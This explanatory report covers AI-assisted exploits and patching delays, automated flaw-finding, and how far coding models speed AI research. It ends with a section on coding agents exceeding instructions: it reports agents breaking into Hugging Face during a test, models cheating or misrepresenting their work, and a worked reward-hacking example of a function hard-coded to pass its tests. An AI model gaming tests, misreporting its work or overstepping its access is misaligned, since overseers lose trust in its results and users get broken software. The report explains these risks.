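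One reported exception to the reliance on known flaws came in May 2026, when Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery may have prevented that. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered the plan. The exploit used a known type of attack on a new flaw. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a tool for managing computer systems.

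Automated attacks are also easier to notice at present. Help Net Security quotes Google's judgement that the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. An agent that spends 23 hours trying one idea after another produces a lot of activity that defenders can detect. This helps a bank with a team monitoring its network, but probably not a dental clinic with no monitoring. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

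Much AI-written attack code doesn't work. After the developers of PHP, a language used to build many websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online and failed when tested. Defenders still wasted time checking each one.

### The rise in zero-days

Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Attackers started using ARTEX that same month, but the August count is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. OKdiario gives an average of 11 a month for 2026. If that average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged only nine or ten, so much of the rise comes from a single month. The annual total also fluctuated before 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, down from an earlier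 record of 100.

The rise could have other causes. Investigators may be catching more attacks, and Google cautions that its numbers change as it learns of past incidents. There may be more vulnerable software to attack, partly because models write so much of it. State hackers may have had more reason to use exploits they had been saving. The best-documented automated system, exploit_agent, can't explain the rise, because it needs a patch to work from, and zero-days don't have one yet.

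AI more plausibly helps attackers exploit known flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly using high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and thinks they may be using AI to study patches. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over the same period, so attackers also had many more published flaws to choose from. A few vendors accounted for many of these disclosures.

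### How much harm AI has added

Measuring the added harm requires knowing which attacks would have happened anyway. A gang that breaks into a clinic with an agent's help might have broken into it a week later without one, or picked a different clinic. In the Binance theft, for example, it is unclear from the public evidence whether the attackers would have failed without the company's internal AI tool.

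Trends in total breaches are only a rough guide. Reuters asked 16 security companies, and ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reports that they described increases of 30% to 100%. Some were turning clients away, and Sygnia said attacks had tripled in a year. These firms sell protection and help after attacks, so reports of surging demand are good publicity for them. Yet Huntress, also in this business, saw no increase, and Sophos said its number of incidents was flat, although each took more paid hours.

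Rapid7's figures may be the most informative, because they separate attacks by severity. The company's incidents rose 41%, but its vice president Christiaan Beek said that the growth was in low-level attacks, while severe ones stayed level. This is roughly what one would expect if agents let criminals attempt far more attacks without making well-defended systems much easier to breach. However, the figures come from only one company, and severe attacks may increase if Google is right that the tools will become stealthier.

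## Whether defenders keep pace

To find the missing check in the dentist's invoice page, a model has to work out what the code would do with an unexpected file name. The answer can help an attacker write an exploit or help the programmer fix the flaw. Programmers often want the exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is real and they can run it again to test the repair. This makes it hard to train a model that helps only one side. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for security work and attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to general coding and reasoning ability.

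After a vulnerability is discovered, defenders have to patch every computer that runs the program, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched computer.

### Nine weeks to fix PHP

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 show how long a fix can take. The security company Wiz found the first on 19 August with the help of AI models. Within two days its researchers could run their own code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, without logging in. They reported the flaw on 24 August. According to Wiz's timeline, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October, two months after Wiz had a working exploit.

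Wiz's researchers say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the flaws were decades old and that proving them exploitable was near the limit of what people could do without AI.

PHP's developers meant to keep details of the flaws secret until the fix was ready. But Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) records that Amazon's decoy servers caught an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, and a security firm that had reported the flaws accidentally posted a video of its exploit. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

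A release protects only the people who install it, and PHP's developers didn't publish one for every version. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, they published only source code that users had to build themselves, and for versions 5.4 to 7.3 they published nothing. If the dentist's nephew built the practice's site on PHP 7.2 and then moved away, someone has to buy a repair from a specialist or move the site to a newer version. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* reports more than 5.1 million PHP servers visible online, but not how many ran an old version. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch quickly to consider taking their systems offline. Doing so would stop the attacks, but the dentist's patients would be unable to use the website.

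Defenders can also learn of a fix late. At the end of June 2026, the developers of GPUStack, a program for managing clusters of AI chips, fixed a flaw that let strangers bypass the login. The flaw became public a month later and got its CVE number only on 4 November, according to DShield's *Scans for LiteLLM/Starlette (CVE-2026-42271, CVE-2026-48710)*, which also reports attempts to exploit it. A company that relies on the CVE register to decide what to update would have missed this fix for four months.

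### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a working exploit and an installed fix. Counting both from the day the fix comes out,

exposure = days until installation − days until a working exploit

If the company installs a fix before attackers have written an exploit, the exposure is zero. Suppose the booking company takes thirty days to install a fix and attackers need ten to write an exploit. The company is exposed for 30 − 10 = 20 days. If AI cuts exploit writing to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. The company would have to install the fix within 21 days to bring the exposure back to 20. If it installed the fix within a week, it would be exposed for at most six days.

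At that point, attackers can gain only one more day by writing exploits faster, while the company could still remove all 29 days of exposure by installing fixes immediately. But a server that nobody updates stays exposed indefinitely, so it hardly matters whether the exploit took ten days or one.

Attackers can also have an exploit before the fix is released. The first recorded PHP attack came four days before the release, so a site that took 30 days to update was exposed for at least 34 days. Open-source projects are especially vulnerable because they often discuss fixes in public. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that strangers were probing his website for path traversal flaws about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. A release would normally follow a week or two later. The probing suggests that automated systems are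 watching such discussions, although a probe is not a working exploit.

Faster repair doesn't shorten the window after a release, because by then only installation matters. It helps earlier, while the flaw is still secret and attackers might find it for themselves. If they have a chance q of doing so on any given day, the chance that they find it during R days of repair work is

1 − (1 − q)^R

If the daily chance q were 0.5%, an invented figure, the chance over the 58 days PHP took to fix the flaw after Wiz's report would be about 25%. A 14-day repair would lower it to 7%. If better models doubled q to 1%, the chance would be 44% over 58 days and 13% over 14 days, so repair speed matters more as attackers' models improve.

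### AI systems that find and repair flaws

AI systems can already patch software flaws quickly in tests. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

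The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. DARPA's often-quoted $152 per task is the cost of one successful submission of any kind. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. A single team would presumably have spent less per flaw, since the seven duplicated each other's work.

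Google has one system, Big Sleep, that looks for software flaws and another, CodeMender, that writes repairs. It said in 2025 that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. It also said that open-source projects had received 72 of CodeMender's repairs in six months, after human researchers had reviewed each one.

Models have also improved at repairing ordinary code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test on 56 flaws in code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. In September 2025, GPT-5 repaired 44 of them, whereas a year earlier GPT-4o had repaired only about half. But the newer models reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file that contained a single harmless line.

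The largest effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers used a related product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic sells these tools, but it plausibly attributes this speed to the customers fixing their own code without having to wait for anyone else.

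Open-source software depends on maintainers, the people who look after a project, often as volunteers. Anthropic scans such projects and publishes a running count. The table compares its count of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) with figures that Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May number of possible flaws comes instead from Anthropic's own update and covers only Mythos Preview.

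| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Reports still arrived much faster than fixes, so the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers had not yet had time to fix some of the newly reported flaws, and Anthropic says it probably misses some unannounced patches.

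Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, thinks the results are worse than the dashboard suggests. He found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates. Most of the reported flaws are still open on either count, but the difference between Garrity's 217 and the dashboard's 629 remains unexplained. Anthropic hadn't answered the magazine's questions when the article came out.

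### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without this outside review.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent an unchecked batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

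Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, but the scanner wrongly labelled nearly all of them as security problems, which maintainers have to deal with first. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he was thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

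Accurate reports can take even more time than false ones, because the maintainer has to fix the flaw instead of just closing the report. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. He told Hacker News readers that about 75% contained something that needed attention. Meanwhile, the wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. The hundreds of PHP exploits that didn't work similarly wasted security teams' time.

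AI can do some of the sorting. Willison uses Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra to pick out the most useful contributions to his own project, and he found reviewing them less burdensome than he expected. But those were mostly ordinary fixes and features for a small tool, and a mistake in curl would affect far more people.

Money would help as well. In March 2026, AI and cloud companies gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws reported to them, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic committed up to $100 million to Glasswing in credits for using its models, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can pay for scanning and drafting repairs, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking those repairs.

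### Who gains in the long run

A company defending its software can scan each version before release, so attackers never get a chance to exploit the flaws it fixes then. It also has the source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. The number of flaws is finite, and once everyone has installed the fix for one, exploits for it no longer work. For these reasons, Anthropic expects software to end up far safer, but it warns of a risky period before then, when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

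The advantage of having the source code disappears for open-source software, which attackers can scan as well. The argument from finite flaws also needs care, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose a project adds a flaws a month and its maintainers find and repair a share r of those present. The number of flaws then settles at

a / r

If ten new flaws appear each month and 5% of unrepaired flaws are fixed each month, the number of unrepaired flaws levels off at 200. If AI doubles the new flaws to 20 a month but raises the monthly share fixed to 20%, the number falls to 100. Defenders therefore gain if the repair rate grows by a larger factor than the number of new flaws per month.

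Nobody knows how close well-tested programs are to running out of serious flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in May that the model had found one vulnerability in curl, a possible sign that few were left, but curl's October release fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The 271 flaws found in Mozilla's Firefox were more than ten times the number an earlier Claude model had found two Firefox versions before. Each better model has so far found flaws that older tools missed.

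The opposing case is mainly about who makes the repairs. Nobody repairs the nephew's website (r is zero), so better models only make its flaws easier to find. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, warned in April that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" because companies' patching routines were not built for this pace, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Glasswing gave early access to some of the world's richest technology companies, while small clinics have no security staff and are now cheap enough to attack.

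Both cases are probably right, since they are mostly about different software. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can send updates to most users automatically, so finding flaws faster should make the browser safer. Forgotten servers and devices that never update will probably become more dangerous, at least until their owners replace them.

### The missing measurements

Anthropic publishes the number of patches, but this doesn't measure how many computers have installed them. Better evidence would be the share of computers still running a vulnerable version one, seven and thirty days after each fix, broken down by size of organisation. If small organisations take as long as before to install fixes while exploits arrive sooner, their exposure is growing, even if the average improves because large companies patch faster.

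Separate searches of the same program could show how many flaws remain. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If the searches find 100 and 80 flaws with 40 in common, the estimated total is 200, of which 60 are still undiscovered. Models with similar training tend to find the same flaws, which makes this estimate too low. In one case of overlap that VulnCheck describes, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. But nobody seems to have published enough matched searches to make such an estimate for important software.

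The most direct evidence would be the number of flaws attackers exploit, but the counts disagree. *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (Bressers, 2026) relays VulnCheck's finding that the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow year over year in the first half of 2026, although far more flaws received CVE numbers. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysis found exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The counts cover different periods and possibly different kinds of flaw, and neither shows how many organisations attackers broke into through each flaw.

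## How far coding models speed up AI development

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaCode, a code-generating model for programming contests. It generated a very large number of programs for each problem, filtered out those that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. In ten simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode did about as well as the median competitor. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) ended its list of possible harms with a two-sentence warning that coding ability could lead to systems that "recursively write and improve themselves".

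Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. AlphaCode was far from capable of this, because it solved contest problems that state what the program must do, and improving an AI model requires working out what to try.

By 2026 an ordinary user could get an AI model to train a small language model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI model to train the largest language model it could, without telling it how. It trained a small one from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer thinks there is less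 direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for the risk AI poses to cybersecurity.

Coding models could speed up AI development by helping the staff of AI companies work faster, even without building a successor on their own. Much of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from the companies themselves.

### Four stages of a research project

Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether a model learns faster if its training text is ordered from easy to hard. The team has to choose this question over others, write code that sorts the text, run the training with and without sorting, and judge whether the difference is real. Coding agents can now do some of the work at each of these steps.

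Models are getting better at choosing what to try. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that models sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But picking the next step in a project already under way is probably easier than deciding which project to spend the next six months on.

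Writing code is the part of AI development that has changed most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading AI companies now leave all their coding to AI.

An agent can also start an experiment and collect the results, as Conitzer's did. It can't make the chips run faster, so a training run that needs three days of computing still takes three days unless someone finds a more efficient method.

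Models have a mixed record at judging the results of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note from AI companies' own reports that models generally beat people at making a program faster or more accurate, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. Success at these tasks can be measured with a single number. Models do much worse at complex debugging, which requires working out why an experiment gave a strange result. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so a person has to check the results.

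One automated system has completed the whole research cycle, from generating ideas and running experiments to writing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper is little evidence of how often such a system produces useful work. The result is still an advance on early 2025, when, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

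### The bottleneck formula

Suppose the sorting project takes ten working days: two to choose the question, four to write the code, three to run the experiment and one to judge the results. If an agent writes the code ten times as fast, that step takes 0.4 days. The whole project then takes 6.4 days, so it is about 1.56 times as fast.

In general,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here, p is the share of the work that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 10, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56.

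| Share of work affected | That share becomes ten times faster | That share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly helps. A team gains much more if AI also speeds up the other stages. So it matters whether agents can choose research questions and judge results, even if they are worse at this than at writing code.

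The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that the amount of work in each stays the same. A team that can produce code quickly may work differently, for example by having an agent make the experiment more efficient so that the run finishes sooner. Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. If the team needs an extra day to check the agent's code, the project takes 7.4 days and the speed-up falls to 1.35.

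### Trials and surveys

The best way to measure s is to give people similar tasks and randomly choose which ones they may use AI for. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. The uncertainty was large (the 95% confidence interval was 2% to 39% longer), but many people had expected AI to speed developers up.

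That result is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up by late 2025 and that the trial may understate the effect. Some developers and tasks dropped out of the comparison, and AI may have helped these most. For example, a programmer who relies on an agent for a tedious job may keep it out of the trial rather than risk having to do it by hand. METR considers this problem so severe that it is changing the study's design.

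Survey estimates are much larger. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate the effect. The March 2025 estimate is especially doubtful because the first trial found a slowdown at about that time.

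These trials and surveys mostly concern ordinary technical work. AI research may benefit more, since AI companies use the newest models first and know their own work well. It may also benefit less, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

### What AI developers report about themselves

Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This doesn't mean that p, the share of development work that AI speeds up, is 0.8, because writing code is only part of the work. The figure also doesn't measure s, how many times faster that work gets. For example, an engineer who used to write a function in an hour may now spend forty minutes describing it to Claude and checking the answer.

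Anthropic also measured lines of code merged per engineer per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding took 40% of the work and became eight times faster, the formula would give a total speed-up of 1.54 times. Even that may be too high, since models can write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

A broader measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite a rise from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement could affect the figure. If that 26% of the work had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, the work as a whole would be 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be higher, because Claude also assists with much of the remaining 74%. It could also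 be lower, because companies probably hand over the easier tasks first.

In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from the company, which Willison reproduces, shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. It rose most steeply from late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research, since a researcher could use $600 of computing a day on failed experiments.

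### Longer software tasks

According to Chan and colleagues, the length of software tasks that models can complete, as METR measures it, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively extrapolate that models could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Such extrapolations are very sensitive to the doubling time. Take a model that could complete 16-hour tasks half the time in March 2026, about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. By July 2028, 28 months later, its successors would have a time horizon of

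- 256 hours, or about six working weeks, if the horizon doubled every seven months
- 2,048 hours, or about one working year, if it doubled every four months
- about 10,300 hours, or five working years, if it doubled every three months

Even the slowest of these would be useful to a research team. But the model would fail at half of its longest tasks, so a company that gives it a six-week project would need to check whether it had succeeded. The test tasks also need clear scoring, while the result of a research project may be hard to judge. Chan and colleagues caution that a model's success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

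### When progress would sustain itself

METR (2026) found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps to improve AI, others only when progress accelerates, and others only when no people take part. On the broadest definition, it is already happening. Because definitions vary, Cunningham and colleagues prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

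In the simplest case, AI does all of a company's research and the number of chips stays fixed. If better software halves the computing power needed to run the models, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, which is usually harder to find because earlier researchers found the easy ones.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers and the amount of work they do in a given time. Efficiency then doubles at a quickening pace if r is greater than 1, a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and a slowing pace if r is less than 1. If r is 2, for example, the next doubling requires 41% more cumulative effort and takes about 71% as long as the last one. If r is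 0.5, the next doubling requires four times the cumulative effort and takes twice as long, even though the workforce keeps growing.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software efficiency and c is a constant. The number λ measures how much faster discovery gets when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate rises with A when r = λ / β is greater than 1.

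Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data for three areas of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

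This calculation has several weaknesses. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. The estimates measure research effort only roughly, by counting the people who published papers in each area. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

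The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. At that value, twice as many researchers would make discoveries about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect large teams to duplicate each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years instead of a year and a half.

AI is a long way from doing all AI research, but full automation would vastly expand the research workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity equals about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's, and that the company would use all this capacity for research rather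 than for customers.

### Limits from computing power, time and data

Twenty million researchers would soon want to run more experiments than the company's chips could handle. Experiments already use most research computing power. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of released models took the other 10%.

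Better software lets a company run the same experiment on fewer chips, but this may speed up research less than is often argued, because informative experiments may have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 10,000 chips, and a test is informative only if it is at least 1% of that size, so it needs 100 chips. If the company doubles the efficiency of its software, the old test needs only 50 chips. But the company now uses the same 10,000 chips to train a model that would have needed 20,000 before, and a test at 1% of that scale again needs 100 chips. The company can run no more tests than before, however many automated researchers it has.

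A better reply is that the 1% might fall. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research could improve these predictions. Some improvements may not need large experiments at all, but others appear only in large experiments. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves on earlier designs much more when there is plenty of computing power than when there is little.

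The evidence doesn't settle how far coding models speed up AI development. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experiments with more research labour, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone couldn't produce a rapid acceleration if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether experiments have to.

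Training also takes time. If each new model needed a three-month run, a company could train at most four successive generations a year, however quickly it did the research. It can partly get around this limit by improving the same model several times after its initial training, or by finding faster ways to train.

Data may be a further limit, especially outside coding and mathematics. Developers can train a model to program by running its code against tests, but they have to wait for real results to learn what a drug does to patients. AI research is closer to programming in this respect, so AI might get much better at improving AI without improving as much at medicine.

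Better models also bring in more revenue, which can pay for more chips and data. This could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not, but more slowly, because making chips and building data centres takes time. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong the effect is now

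Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index gain from better software) > 1

For the first, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so twice the effort goes with twice the efficiency and the return is 1. For the third, they use 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

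For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over those 16 points.

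Even 9% is probably too high. If the true improvement was twofold, the gain is about 4% per point. Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research depends on more than labour.

But the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Ho, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. However, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the use of coding models suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation gives some reason to think that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but a fairly small error could reverse that conclusion.

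The gain per point will probably also change as models improve. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of the early models could do useful research. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger, and Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Bursts of progress that fade

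AI could also speed up one part of AI research for a while and then run into a limit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, with the easy improvements on the low branches and the hard ones on the high branches. So far agents have mostly made the easy improvements. Progress is quick while plenty of these remain, but it is a poor guide to how agents will do once only the hard ones are left.

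Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, an agent can at most double its speed. And a model's total cost depends on several processes. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and agents can improve only one of them, making that step free would only halve the cost of training. This is the bottleneck formula with p = 0.5.

Agents will probably do best on tasks where improvements are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. They may do worse at inventing new model designs, because testing one requires an expensive training run. Rapid progress on the easily checked tasks could still produce a discovery that helps with model design.

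### Forecasts and missing data

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The forecasts concern different events, so they don't show how much opinion has changed. Clark knows more than most people about what Anthropic's models can do, but he also has a financial interest in the company.

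A METR note that shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It calls for AI companies to publish more data. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they split research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, or how quickly their software has become more efficient since 2024.

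A direct test would be to give some randomly chosen research teams a new model several weeks before the others, and compare how much they achieve. AI companies could do this each time they release a model internally. They would need a better measure of achievement than lines of code, such as how much each team reduced the cost of training a model of a given ability.

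## Coding agents that exceed their instructions

A coding agent can do things its user never wanted even when nobody is attacking or misusing it. One cause is that developers reward models for passing tests, and a program can pass its tests without doing what it is meant to do. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, while taking a test.

### Passing the test without doing the job

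Suppose the booking company asks an agent for a function that reports whether an appointment slot is free. The tests cover one slot that a patient has booked and one that is open:

```
assert is_free("3 Nov 09:00") == False
assert is_free("3 Nov 09:30") == True
```

An honest solution looks up the slot in the calendar. But the agent could also write this:

```
def is_free(slot):
    return slot != "3 Nov 09:00"
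```

The function passes both tests but would let patients double-book every other slot in the diary. This is reward hacking. The agent could also cheat by editing the tests or finding a finished solution somewhere it wasn't meant to look.

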